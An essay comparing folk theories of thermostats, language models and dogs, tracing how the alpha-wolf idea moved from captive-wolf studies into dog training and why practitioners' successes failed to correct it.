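# How wrong theories of dogs and language models persist among the people who work with them

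## What a folk theory is and why practice may not correct it

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how something works, which people build from experience and hearsay and use to decide what to do. People hold folk theories about illness, car engines, social media feeds and one another. Dog trainers hold them about dogs, and people who write instructions for chatbots hold them about language models, the programs behind the chatbots. Both groups are practitioners, people who work with a system regularly to get results, but those results often don't correct their mistakes. The alpha model, the view that dogs compete for top rank and obey only an owner who holds it, for example, persisted through years of daily practice.

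In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton called a theory "folk" if a social group shares it and its members acquired it from everyday experience or from each other. Kempton called it a "theory" because it uses abstractions, which apply to similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Institutionalized theories, by contrast, are ones that specialists acquire from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

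Specialists can hold folk theories too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, not how sophisticated the speaker is. Some folk theories begin as careful expert arguments. "Stochastic parrots" started as shorthand for a broad critique of language models' scale, their data and the harm their text can do. It became a folk theory when people dropped the argument and used the phrase as a complete account of what such models are.

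Folk psychology is the kind of folk theory that explains behaviour by wants, beliefs, feelings or motives. Everyone uses it on friends and colleagues, but philosophers disagree about whether it is really a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes a mainstream view in analytic philosophy that treats it as one, with principles about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. The main rival view denies that understanding other people rests on any theory at its core. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats talk of beliefs and desires as a heuristic for quick, rough predictions about many sorts of system, which people can use without assuming that the words correspond to real inner items. So someone who says a dog "wants to be boss" may be stating a theory or may only be predicting what the dog will do next.

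Users of the same system can form either kind of folk theory about it. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a paper on semi-autonomous cars, describes a 2020 study of Spotify listeners. Some thought the recommendation algorithm was a social being that watched them, and others thought it was a machine they could train.

### The thermostat as a valve

Kempton chose the home thermostat because nobody has to study it in school, yet many people adjust one more than once a day. The study used interviews with 30 Michigan households about energy use in general and closer interviews with 12 people about warmth and thermostats. These revealed two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace, which runs at a single rate, on and off to keep the room near the setting. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much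 heat the furnace gives out, as a tap controls water. Engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct.

Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, expressed the valve theory most clearly, comparing the thermostat dial to a car's gas pedal. If he felt cold, he might turn it up high to get heat fast, then turn it down after a while.

Suppose a house is at 60°F and its owner wants it at 70. The owner sets the dial to 85. Because 60 is below 85, the thermostat switches the furnace on, and the furnace runs at its only speed. The air reaches 70 forty minutes later, just as it would have with the dial at 70. The owner then turns the dial back to 70, and the furnace stops. Everything the owner saw agrees with the valve theory, since a high setting brought heat and a lower one cut it off. But the owner never saw how long the house would have taken to warm up with the dial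 at 70 from the start. Comparing the two settings would require heating the house twice from the same indoor temperature, in the same weather, and timing both.

Other everyday observations fit the valve theory. If the dial stays at 85, the house becomes too hot, as it would with a valve left open. A moderate setting keeps the temperature steady, which Bill explained by saying that the heat coming in then equals the heat disappearing. He also remembered that the vents felt hotter or cooler at different settings, as they would with a valve. An ordinary furnace could give the same impression, because a vent feels hot while the furnace runs and cool after it stops, and a high setting keeps the furnace running longer.

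In some respects the valve theory even leads to better decisions than the feedback theory. Higher settings do burn more fuel, because a warmer house loses more heat through its shell, and a valve theorist predicts this correctly without any theory of heat loss. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who reasoned from the feedback theory, insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to warm everything up again, but turning it down does save fuel. A person who comes in from the cold may also feel comfortable sooner if the dial is set above the final temperature for a time, because walls and clothing warm up more slowly than air. Kempton's support for this last point is weaker, since it rests on a thought experiment and he grants in a footnote that the size of the effect still needed working out.

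Bill once saw evidence against his theory when his parents' furnace went on and off by itself during the night. He decided that some thermostats have a higher "level of sophistication" and kept the valve theory for the rest. Seven months later he told Kempton that the interview had forced the feedback theory on him: "I discovered it for the moment, but later forgot it." Three other people said they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of turning up the dial for faster heat. Kempton thinks they failed because they were passing on a single belief when they needed to replace a whole theory, which already worked well enough and which the spouse had never put into words.

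The study's weak point is the link between belief and behaviour. Kempton had automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey houses, some showing the constant adjustments expected of a valve theorist, but no interviews with the residents. His companion study, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, combined interviews with instruments in seven Michigan houses. One belonged to Jonelle, a nutritionist who lived with her mother, three grandchildren and occasional visitors. The household's settings ranged from 50 to 86°F in a single week, with no daily pattern. She compared a high setting to preheating an oven with a higher flame. She had also noticed that turning the dial up slightly, to 70, often seemed to do nothing, and that she had to turn it further to hear the furnace start. A temperature switch does this when the room is already at 70, but she took it as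 a reason to turn the dial further. Her method worked for the family, who turned the heat up when the house fell to about 70 and down when it passed 80. By a rough estimate, the house used more energy the following year, when a new head of household left the dial at one slightly higher setting.

Nobody knows precisely how common the valve theory was or is. Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 per cent of Americans used at least part of it, based on the 12 in-depth interviews and two small studies by others. Later British work suggests the theories are harder to tell apart. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* found people who fitted the feedback theory, but the other proposed theories were ambiguous. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed 47 flats for a year and classed 49 per cent of households as behaving like feedback theorists because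 they changed the setting when the weather changed. Kempton had derived that same habit from the valve theory, so records of thermostat settings seem to be poor evidence of what the user believes.

The valve theory has lasted. In 2019 the Canadian electricity utility BC Hydro was still correcting it in *Thermostat wars*, on a list of misconceptions behind couples' quarrels. The next item was the idea that a steady temperature saves money, which was the mistake made by the husband in Kempton's study who held the feedback theory. The valve theory is partly right about some heating systems. Bryan Texas Utilities' *Winter Weather Myths & Facts* warns heat pump owners that raising the setting by several degrees can switch on auxiliary heating strips, which give extra heat but are expensive to run.

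### What a good result tests

A warm house shows that turning the dial up is a way to warm a house. It supports the valve theory over the feedback theory only if the feedback theory made a warm house less likely, and it did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence, makes this exact:

odds of valve over feedback after the result = odds before × P(result if valve) ÷ P(result if feedback)

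When both theories predict the result equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, whether after one evening or a thousand. In general, results test the action taken, and they test the theory behind it only where a rival theory predicts a different result. Practice can therefore reliably correct people's methods without teaching them anything about why those methods work. However, Kempton reported that people choose the feedback theory on their own when they can see the heating system operate.

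The thermostat also shows that a theory of how something works, the words people use for it, and the method the theory recommends can persist separately. Bill still held the valve theory, but he sometimes set the dial at the temperature he finally wanted and put up with the cold, as a feedback theorist would, because a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" told him that cranking it up was sinful. Jonelle could describe the furnace kicking back in once the house had cooled, in terms an engineer would accept, but she still used the dial as if it controlled a gas ring. Wording can also make a correct theory sound wrong. Some of Kempton's informants held the correct theory but spoke of the thermostat "feeling it is too cold", as if a little person sat inside with a switch. In the physics classrooms that Kempton cites, students learned the new terms but fitted them to the theory of motion they already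 held.

### Language models in outline

A language model is a program that developers train to continue text, using large amounts of it, and then train further to answer and act as an assistant. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training works in a network of simple units that pass numbers from layer to layer. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and when the output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve it.

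In the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The penalty for each guess is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training changes the weights to lower the average penalty over a huge body of text. The second stage uses examples of good answers to instructions, along with reward signals that developers derive from human preferences between answers. As Lin stresses, both stages change the same weights, so the assistant's manner is part of the model and not a filter on top of it.

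After training, a model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use. A user influences the model through the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The prompt can also contain the product maker's instructions (often invisible to the user), the conversation so far, and any documents the product has fetched. Telling a chatbot that it made a mistake adds text to the prompt but doesn't change the weights. If a product appears to remember someone from last week, it has usually stored notes outside the model and put them back into the prompt.

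At each step, the model outputs a list of probabilities for possible tokens, and the product picks a token from it. It can always pick the most likely token, or it can draw at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. The chosen token is added to the text and the process repeats, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. This is why the same prompt, sent twice, can produce two different answers.

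Random sampling makes it harder to learn from practice with a language model than with a thermostat. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly six times in ten. A user gets a wrong answer, adds a phrase that has no effect, and tries again. Six times in ten the new answer is right, and the phrase appears to have worked. Detecting a real improvement from 60 to 65 per cent, by the usual statistical standards, takes roughly 1,500 runs of each version of the prompt. Few professional prompt writers run a test like this before they recommend a phrase to a colleague.

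### Trained, and hard to see into

Dogs and language models are both trained in the sense that the consequences of behaviour change later behaviour. A trainer gives a dog food for sitting, and the dog sits more often. Developers reward the answers that human raters prefer, and similar answers become more probable. In both cases, people choose what to reward but not the inner workings that produce the rewarded behaviour. The likeness doesn't go much further. A dog comes with its own senses and motives and learns from its owner every day, whereas someone typing into a chatbot is not training it and is more like Jonelle at her thermostat than a dog trainer.

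The inner workings of dogs and language models are hard to understand for different reasons. Nobody can directly observe what a dog wants, so people infer it from behaviour, as they do with each other. A language model's developers can read every weight and every intermediate number, but they have trouble working out what the numbers do. "Nobody really knows how they work internally," according to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research page of Anthropic, which builds such models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the company's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms and towards work of more immediate use for safety, partly because of a worry that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is less cautious and offers the working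 hypothesis that researchers can now understand most of the individual units in even the largest models. If that is right, it is a great advance for laboratories, but someone with only a chat window still cannot see inside the model.

People can often predict a system well without any view of how it works. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media feeds and asked which of two new posts the algorithm behind the feed would rank higher. People predicted well, even when the algorithm was a language model, if it ranked posts by a single familiar idea and applied that idea the way they understood it. When any of those conditions failed, their accuracy fell to near chance. Since good prediction doesn't require knowing the mechanism, a practitioner's success with a system is weak evidence that the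 practitioner's explanation of it is true.

For each belief about wolves, dogs or language models, then, there are four things to find out: where it came from, what seemed to confirm it to the people who used it, what tested it, and what happened to it afterwards. An observation counts as a test only if it could have come out differently if a rival theory were true. The last question has to be asked separately of the theory, the vocabulary and the method.

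## The alpha wolf in zoology, from captive packs to wild families

The alpha model of dogs rests on an older idea about wolves that came from studying them in a zoo. Its source is Rudolf Schenkel's *Expression Studies on Wolves*, published in German in 1947. Schenkel, a zoologist in Basel, Switzerland, wrote mostly about how wolves use their faces, ears, tails and hindquarters when they meet. He described how the animals ranked first, to explain what these signals were for, and later writers took up the few pages on rank.

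### Ten wolves at Basel Zoo

Schenkel watched the wolves of the Basel Zoological Garden from 1934 to 1942. The zoo kept two packs in succession, with up to ten wolves in an enclosure of about 10 by 20 metres. The wolves were of two kinds, one larger than the other, and he could not find out where they had come from.

In these packs, each sex had its own ranking. The top male and the top female formed a pair, and Schenkel labelled both with the Greek letter alpha. He saw them defend their places by "incessant control and repression" of rivals of their own sex. Every winter the wolves first grew friendlier, then violent rivalries broke out within each sex and lasted until a rank order formed. High-ranking wolves of the larger kind also attacked the smaller ones. Several might attack the same animal over a long period, sometimes wounding it fatally.

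Schenkel's account is milder than its reputation. He wrote that real fights generally broke out only between contenders for the alpha position, and seldom even then. Most disputes went no further than a threat or a show of status. He described the rank order as an unstable balance that shifted with the season and the make-up of the pack. Rivalry was strongest, he wrote, in a large pack that had both sexes present, with one in the majority, and no chance to hunt or to fight other wolves. A zoo can create all of these conditions. The enclosure also kept the lead pair from leaving the others after the mating season, which he believed a wild pair would do.

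He relied on that belief to apply his zoo findings to wild wolves. He wrote that no thorough study of wild wolf society existed, but that the animal novels of Ernest Thompson Seton, Jack London and others gave "an approximate picture". In this picture, wolves gather into a pack at the start of winter, compete for leadership and mates, and split up when the lead pair goes off to raise pups. If wild packs form this way, a zoo group of adults that don't know each other is a reasonable model of one.

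Schenkel mentioned in a footnote that wild packs might be families. Young and Goldman, in a 1944 book on North American wolves, had described a pack as generally a pair with their yearling or two-year-old offspring. If they were right, the zoo pack was a poor model, because most members of a wild pack would be growing up under their own parents and would have little reason to fight them for the lead.

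### A wild den in Alaska

Adolph Murie had also published observations of wild wolves by then, in *The Wolves of Mount McKinley*, a 1944 National Park Service report that Schenkel did not cite. In 1940 Murie spent about 195 hours watching a den on the East Fork River in Alaska, mostly from a ridge half a mile away. The adults rested at the den by day and hunted at night. Often nothing moved for three or four hours, and he called the routine "unexciting and quiet".

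In *Howlin' Wolf*, a short history, the wolf biologist Mysłajek (2015) credits Murie with the view that a pack is a male, a female and their offspring. Murie's own evidence fits that view less neatly, because the den had two more adult males and another adult female besides the parents and pups, and two further males joined during the summer. He could not tell whether the extra adults were grown offspring, the mother's brothers and sister, or unrelated. One of the males had no mate in the group but seemed to be its "lord and master", and the others usually cowered as they approached him.

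That sounds like an alpha wolf, but the American biologist L. David Mech disagreed in an interview for International Wolf's *50 Years in Print, L. David Mech's The Wolf Remains Relevant* (2020). He said that Murie could not have known which male was the father, and that the description would fit a breeding male with maturing offspring. This is plausible, but nobody can check it now. Murie's notes are better evidence against the winter assembly, because they indicate that these wolves stayed together from year to year. He was fairly sure that the adults at the den in 1940 were the ones he had seen travelling together in 1939, and one of the extra males was back with the mother in 1941.

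### From the zoo to the standard book

People had hunted wolves for so long that wild ones were hard to watch, and researchers mostly studied their social life in captivity. George Rabb studied a captive group in Chicago in the 1960s, and Erik Zimen, a pupil of the animal behaviourist Konrad Lorenz, studied another in the 1970s. According to Mysłajek, Zimen's work supported most of Schenkel's findings.

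Michael Fox extended the idea in 1971 by looking for the temperament of future "alpha or leader wolves" in litters of captive pups. In the study of animal behaviour, dominance is a relationship in which one of two animals regularly defers to the other, but Fox treated it as something closer to a trait that a wolf has from early life. Zimen's results counted against this, since his captive wolves gained and lost alpha status.

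The captive studies had similar results partly because they shared a design. Mech (1999) pointed out in *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs* that researchers usually put together wolves from various sources and often kept them together for years, past the age when wild wolves would have left. He compared this to studying human family life in refugee camps. A second or third captive group could confirm Schenkel's description of captive wolves, but not that it applied to wild packs, because each study again used wolves put together in captivity.

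Mech himself did more than anyone to spread the idea. He wrote *The Wolf: Ecology and Behavior of an Endangered Species* in the late 1960s and published it in 1970. It was the first synthesis of wolf research since 1944, and Mech relied on Schenkel's paper because it was still the main work on wolves' social behaviour. By 2008, more than 120,000 copies of the book were in circulation, and most other general books on wolves had drawn on it (Mech, 2008, *Whatever Happened to the Term "Alpha Wolf"?*).

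The book did say that packs are usually families. In his 1999 paper, Mech cites it for that and for the point that any wolf that breeds automatically becomes an alpha. But he also lists it among the works that presented the pack as a group "ever vying for dominance". Readers evidently remembered the rivalry, since Mech recalled that by the 1990s people kept asking him how much a wolf had to fight to become an alpha.

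### Thirteen summers on Ellesmere Island

From the late 1970s, biologists who tracked wild wolves were working out how packs form. Most young wolves leave their parents at one or two years old, look for a mate that has also left home, and start a pack by having pups. This already contradicted the idea that wolves assemble into packs in winter. But according to Mech, nobody had yet counted who deferred to whom in a wild pack.

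He did so on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, at 80 degrees north, where wolves had met so few hunters that they were relatively unafraid of people. In 1986 he got one pack used to his presence, and he returned every summer until 1998. He and an assistant spent time with the wolves every day, knew each one by sight, and sometimes watched from a metre away.

They noted each time a wolf's posture showed submission to another wolf. Usually this was active submission, in which a wolf approaches excitedly with its ears lowered and its tail wagging, and licks up at the other's mouth. In passive submission, a wolf rolls onto its side or back and the other sniffs its groin. Mech did not count cases where one wolf merely stood over another that was lying down, or encounters over food other than begging.

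In the summers of 1990 and 1991, the pack's three adults were a breeding male, a breeding female, and an older female past breeding. Mech recorded 80 acts of submission among them.

| Wolf that submitted | To the breeding male | To the breeding female | To the older female | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding male | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Breeding female | 35 | – | 1 | 36 |
| Older female | 26 | 17 | – | 43 |
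| Total | 61 | 18 | 1 | 80 |

The breeding male received 61 of the 80 acts, or 76 per cent. If the wolves ranked in the order breeding male, breeding female, older female, 78 of the 80 acts (35 + 26 + 17) were by a lower-ranking wolf towards a higher-ranking one. One of the two exceptions was by the male, when he approached his mate in a den with young pups. The counts for other years, when the pack also had yearlings or two-year-olds, are similar. Over all the summers Mech tabulated, the breeding male received 152 of 217 acts.

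So this wild pack had a clear rank order, yet in 13 summers Mech saw no contest for dominance.

We can't tell from the table alone which theory is right. A pack whose leader had fought his way to the top could produce much the same numbers as a pack led by a father, just as a warm house fits both theories of the thermostat. The theories differ on how the leader gained his position. The absence of fights is some evidence that he didn't win it by fighting. The tracking studies are stronger evidence, because they show that a typical breeding pair founds its pack and has no established leader to defeat.

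High rank also brought less control than the word "alpha" suggests. In 1998 the breeding female greeted her mate submissively while holding a long bone. She snapped at him when he tried to take it, and she kept it through an hour of further attempts. In another summer Mech threw the male a hare of about five kilograms. The female snatched it from his mouth and carried it to the den, and he didn't try to get it back. When he got a second hare, he ate the head and took the rest to her. Pups, which ranked below everyone, ate before their older siblings when food was short. Mech concluded that the main practical benefit of dominance was choosing who got the food.

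Some of the 61 acts may have been requests for a meal, because Mech could not tell active submission from begging and the breeding male brought home much of the food. Mech answered that the female also submitted passively to the male three times, which has nothing to do with begging, and that she submitted to him in 1998 when she already had the bone. This makes it likely that she ranked below him, but it doesn't show how many of the other acts were about rank.

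### What the summers could not show

Mech studied one pack, and the same male led it in every tabulated year but 1998. Mech observed the pack only in summer, whereas wolves mate in late winter. Schenkel had placed the violent rivalries in winter and believed that wild pairs lived apart from their rivals in summer, so he too would have expected a quiet summer. Mech argued that winter should also be calm in most packs, since they have a single breeding pair and the young usually leave before they could compete with it. This is a good argument, but he based it on the ages at which wolves leave and breed, and had not watched the Ellesmere pack in the mating season.

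The notes to his tables contain an example of what he could have missed. The pack's breeding female in 1988 and 1989 was still there in 1990 and 1991, but a younger female, a yearling in 1988, had replaced her as the breeder. In 1988 the yearling submitted to the older wolf nine times, and the older wolf never submitted to her. In 1990 and 1991 the older wolf submitted 17 times and the younger one once. The change happened between two summers, when nobody was watching. The older wolf may have stopped breeding, or the two may have fought.

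Observers can also disagree about what they see. In 1994 the breeding female pinned her two-year-old daughter to the ground several times and once dominated her for 15 minutes. Mech granted that some people would call the pinning hostile, but to him it looked like a mother dealing with a pup she could not control.

Peterson, Jacobs and colleagues (2002), in *Leadership behavior in relation to dominance and reproductive status in gray wolves*, filled part of the winter gap. The team, which included Mech, followed three packs in Yellowstone National Park between 1997 and 1999, usually from about a kilometre away, and had wolves in view for 499 hours. The dominant breeding pair led for 71 per cent of the travelling time and started 70 of the 104 group activities whose beginning the observers saw. Males and females led about equally, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single alpha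 male in command. But even this study has few observations from the mating season itself, because its periods of daily tracking began in mid-November and at the start of March, before and after that season.

### Packs with several breeders

Two of the three Yellowstone packs had more than one breeding female. In one they were mother and daughter, and in the other, the Druid Peak pack, they were sisters. One sister was dominant even though the other had pups first, so parenthood cannot explain the relationship between them. Peterson and colleagues avoided the word "alpha" for most of their paper because it suggests a pecking order with a fixed place for every wolf, but they accepted it as shorthand for the dominant breeder in a pack like Druid Peak.

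Mech had made the same exception in 1999. He wrote that "alpha" might still be useful for large packs with several litters, and cited an earlier report by Gordon Haber of intense rivalries in one such pack during the breeding season. Some wild wolves do gain their position by displacing another. *Thinking Like a Wolf*, a Publishers Weekly review of a book in Rick McIntyre's series *Alpha Wolves of Yellowstone*, mentions a female that took her sister's place as the alpha.

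Packs with several breeders are uncommon, though estimates vary by place and period. Peterson and colleagues put them at 6 to 8 per cent of all packs. In Scientific American's *Is the Alpha Wolf Idea a Myth?* (2023), the biologist David Ausband estimated 10 to 15 per cent for the northern Rocky Mountains before hunting resumed there in 2009, and said he had since found only one case in Idaho. More young wolves stay with their packs in Yellowstone, because elk are plentiful and wolves that leave risk attack by neighbouring packs. The Druid Peak pack there reached 37 wolves in 2001. Ausband still uses "alpha" for packs with several breeders, because one female remains "calling the shots".

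Parents in wild packs can also be rough with their own young. In July 2009, on Ellesmere Island, Mech and a colleague filmed an old male forcing down a younger one, probably his son, for six and a half minutes. Whenever the younger wolf tried to get up, the older one pushed him down again. In Mech's experience, such bouts usually end within 30 seconds. They had drugged the old male earlier that day to fit a radio collar, which might have affected his behavior, but they had seen him treat a packmate in much the same way before that. They suggested that adults may harass maturing offspring until the offspring leave. If so, some families use force, although in this case it would drive away a possible rival rather than decide who leads.

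### The claim that failed

The field studies refuted the claim that typical wild packs consist of rival adults, with leaders who won their rank by fighting and keep it by force. They also refuted the assumption that wolves assemble into packs each winter, which had made captive packs look like a good model of wild ones.

Mech showed that the hierarchy in most wolf packs comes from parents having offspring. He did not prove that wolves have no hierarchy, as people sometimes say, and his own tables record dominance among wild wolves in detail. Wolves in large packs also compete for breeding places, and packs fight each other, which *Territoriality and inter pack aggression in gray wolves* (2016) explains as a defence of pups and food. Nor did Mech's work refute Schenkel's observations. Asked in 2020 what was wrong with applying "alpha" to captive packs of unrelated wolves, Mech answered "probably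 nothing", according to International Wolf.

Mech and Ausband differ mainly over the word "alpha". Mech agreed in 2008 that it was not incorrect for a pack with several breeders, but he preferred "dominant female" or "matriarch" because those terms don't imply a fight. For an ordinary pack, he wanted biologists to say "breeding male", "breeding female" or simply "parents".

### Mech's attempt to withdraw the idea

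Mech's fellow biologists changed their language gradually. The 448-page book on wolves that he edited with Luigi Boitani in 2003 mentions "alpha" in only six places, each time to explain why the term is outdated. Five years later, 19 wolf biologists published a long article on breeding pairs without using the term. But Mech reported that in conversation some colleagues still said "alpha" and then corrected themselves, while others seemed unaware of the issue. He guessed that general acceptance might take about 20 years. His article appeared in the magazine of the International Wolf Center, which he had founded, and he was the magazine's technical editor. The same issue offered readers an "Alpha Wolf" membership for $1,000.

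Mech's own book was harder to change. When the University of Minnesota Press brought out the paperback in 1981, he had time to add only a three-page preface, mostly on where wolves now lived. By 2009 he was complaining on his website that the book was still in print despite his "numerous pleas to the publisher", as quoted in the blog post *Alpha Male a Mistaken Trope* (2009). An e-book followed in 2011, twelve years after he published the refutation. In 2020 he told International Wolf that "alpha" had become rare in scientific journals but reporters and popular authors still used it, and he blamed himself for publicizing it in a book that was still on sale.

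Mech writes on his website, on a page called *Wolf News and Information*, that the book went out of print in 2022. It had been on sale for 52 years, and for the last 23 Mech had been telling people that its best-known idea was wrong.

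## How the alpha model reached dog training

When Mech published his correction in 1999, dog owners had been pinning their pets to the floor in the name of the alpha wolf for two decades. His correction was about wolves, and the alpha model of dogs needed several further claims to get from a zoo enclosure in Basel to a dog that won't come when called. The University of Illinois' *Social Dominance Theory in Dogs*, a set of course notes, gives the gist. People extrapolated from wolves to dogs, assumed that a misbehaving dog is striving for higher rank, and concluded that they had to use force. In full, the inference goes like this:

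1. Wolves compete for rank within their pack.
2. Dogs are like wolves in this respect.
3. A dog counts the people it lives with as members of its pack.
4. A dog that disobeys or threatens a person is making a bid for higher rank.
5. Forcing the dog to submit ends the bid, and the dog then obeys.

A person can accept any of these claims and reject the next. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, all five together would have only about a 33 per cent chance. The field studies of wolves undermined the first claim and removed the original support for the others, which could still be true. Dogs might compete for rank even if most wolves don't. Force might also stop a behaviour for reasons unrelated to rank, so the last claim needs its own evidence.

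### Force came before the wolf

Trainers used force on dogs long before they had a wolf theory to justify it. In 1910, 37 years before Schenkel's paper on wolves, Konrad Most wrote a manual that appeared in English as *Training Dogs* (1954). Most was a Prussian police officer who ran a state training center for police dogs in Berlin, and he saw training as a contest for mastery. In a passage that Today's Veterinary Practice quotes, he gave the aim of training as the dog's "permanent and unconditional surrender", with peace returning "as soon as the man is victorious".

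William Koehler, who had trained war dogs in California and later worked for the Walt Disney Studios, published *The Koehler Method of Dog Training* in 1962. *Kinder Than A Monk?*, an article by the trainer Pat Miller in Whole Dog Journal from about 1999, says his books recommended shock collars, a slingshot, and lifting the dog off the ground by its choke chain as remedies for problem dogs. If a dog dug holes, the owner was to fill one with water and hold the dog's head under until it nearly lost consciousness. According to Miller, Koehler described dogs as resentful, deceitful and deliberately defiant. This folk psychology can justify punishment without any mention of wolves.

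Gentler methods were old too. W. N. Hutchinson recommended a form of reward training for gun dogs in 1848, and Stephen Hammond advised praise and meat in 1882. So the wolf theory gave people who already used force a reason that sounded like zoology, rather than turning kind trainers into harsh ones. Even an owner who was very fond of the dog could believe the theory.

### The alpha roll

*How to Be Your Dog's Best Friend*, published in 1978, was the book that linked the use of force in dog training to wolf behaviour. It was written by the Monks of New Skete, who bred and trained German shepherds at their monastery in Cambridge, New York. For serious misbehaviour, the book recommended an "alpha-wolf rollover", now called the alpha roll, in which the owner forces the dog onto its back and holds it there. Miller remembers the monks also justifying rolling a dog, or shaking it by the scruff,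 by explaining that it copied the way a mother dog reprimands her pups.

Wolves sometimes pin each other, as Mech saw on Ellesmere Island. But a submissive wolf often rolls over without being forced, and the longest pinning Mech described looked like part of driving a grown son out of the pack, which is not a dog owner's goal.

Many readers found the book kind. McConnell, a zoologist and dog trainer, recalled in a 2017 review that it felt like "a balm of benevolence" beside Koehler. The monks wrote about listening to the dog and about the bond between dog and owner. Miller came across the book in 1983 and used its scruff shakes and alpha rolls on a sensitive young kelpie whenever the dog "had the audacity to challenge my corrections". Both women later rejected the methods, but at the time they were comparing the monks favorably with harsher trainers. That comparison could not show whether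 a dog that resists a leash is trying to take its owner's rank.

The monks' next book, on raising puppies, still promoted the alpha roll in 1991. Job Michael Evans, the roll's best-known teacher and the writer of the monks' books, reportedly told a trainers' conference in 1993 that he had stopped teaching it because too many owners had been bitten trying it. He also said he could not revise the books because the monks held the copyright. This account comes from one listener, the Australian trainer Kaye Hargreaves, whose recollection Whole Dog Journal printed about six years later.

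In 2002 the monks brought out a second edition and withdrew the roll. They called the conditions for using it "too risky and demanding for the average dog owner" and said that safer methods worked just as well in the long run, but they did not say they had been wrong about dogs. In *How to Be Your Dog's Best Friend* (2009), a review of that edition on The Spotted Tongue, a blogger complained that the book still taught owners to lift a dog's front feet off the ground by its jowls or neck and shake it, and to hit a dog under the chin hard enough to make it yelp. Fifteen years after the second edition, *Let Dogs Be Dogs*, by one of the monks and the trainer Marc Goldberg, still told owners to be strong pack leaders and to correct a dog with quick jerks of the leash. McConnell reported that it was already Amazon's best-selling book on dog training.

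Experience led the monks to change their minds about one technique, pinning a dog, after 24 years. An owner getting bitten is good evidence that pinning is dangerous, but it doesn't explain why the dog misbehaved in the first place.

### Pack leaders on television

Cesar Millan took the idea to a far larger audience. His programme *Dog Whisperer* ran on the National Geographic Channel from 2004 to 2012. It began five years after Mech's paper and two years after the monks had given up the roll. Millan teaches that dogs are pack animals with a leader and followers, and that the owner has to be the leader. Anamarie Johnson, a canine behaviour consultant at Arizona State University, said in Science Friday's *The Long Legacy Of The Alpha Wolf Myth* (2023) that television and social media had revived the idea. Her clients had kept their dogs off the couch so that the dogs wouldn't think of themselves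 as alpha.

Some teachers of pack leadership reject force. The English trainer Jan Fennell tells owners to use consistent signals to show a dog that they are the alpha. She accepts most of the argument from wolf behavior to dog training, and rejects only the last step, that owners should physically dominate their dogs.

### Dogs are not quite wolves

Today's wolves are related to dogs but are probably not their ancestors. According to Borns-Weil (2025), in *Social Behavior of Dogs*, dogs arose from wolves between 11,000 and 16,000 years ago, and the kind of wolf they came from is likely extinct.

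Dogs that live without owners also organise themselves differently from wolves. Bradshaw, Blackwell and Casey (2015), in *Dominance in domestic dogs*, list three differences. Free-ranging dogs mostly scavenge, while wolves can hunt large prey together. Most adults in a dog group try to breed, whereas a wolf pack usually has one breeding pair. A mother dog generally raises her pups alone, without the help that older offspring give in a wolf pack. If the order in a typical wolf pack comes from parents living with their young, groups of free-ranging dogs lack the family structure that produces it. Dogs may still form rank orders, but we can only find out by observing dogs.

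### Rank among dogs

Two dogs can have a settled relationship without belonging to a hierarchy. Suppose Rex always gives way to Bella, Bella to Max, and Max to Rex. Each pair has a clear winner, but the three can't be ranked. Researchers call a hierarchy linear if it has no such loops, so that the top dog defers to nobody, the next dog only to the top one, and so on down. If coin tosses decided the winner of each pair among three dogs, the order would be linear three-quarters of the time, so a linear order in such a small group could easily be chance. In a group of 20 or more, anything close to a linear order is unlikely to arise by chance.

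An earlier paper, also called *Dominance in domestic dogs* (Bradshaw, Blackwell and Casey, 2009), described a group of neutered males that mixed freely at a rehoming centre run by the charity Dogs Trust. After six months of observation, the researchers could see relationships between pairs of dogs but no overall hierarchy.

Trisko and Smuts (2015), in *Dominance relationships in a group of domestic dogs*, found a different pattern among 24 neutered pet dogs, male and female, at a daycare. When one dog showed submission to another, the other rarely returned it, and the dogs formed a significantly linear hierarchy. Older dogs outranked younger ones, but size did not affect rank. The aggression was mostly threats without contact, and no fight caused an injury. Many pairs never showed each other any submission or aggression.

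There are 276 possible pairs among 24 dogs. Bradshaw's group cites figures from Trisko's earlier account of the daycare: 7 per cent competitive, 22 per cent friendly with submission, 21 per cent friendly or submissive in both directions, and 50 per cent neither friendly nor submissive. The group describes these figures as shares of encounters, but they look more like shares of pairs, because *Affiliation, dominance and friendship among companion dogs* (Trisko, Smuts and Sandel, 2016) sorts the daycare pairs into four very similar types. If so, at most 29 per cent of the pairs had a one-sided relationship.

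This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. The rank relationships in a group of dogs can form a linear order even if most pairs have no such relationship. The result also depends on which behaviors the observers count. *Dominance in Domestic Dogs* (van der Borg, Schilder and colleagues, 2015) found a strongly linear order in another group based on submission, but not on aggression.

The best evidence that rank can matter to dogs comes from a large free-ranging pack in Rome, where researchers linked rank to leadership and breeding success. Bradshaw and colleagues had written in 2009 that hierarchy had little to do with reproduction in feral dogs. In 2015 they accepted the Rome findings but suggested the pack might be unusual, since most free-ranging dogs forage alone or in pairs.

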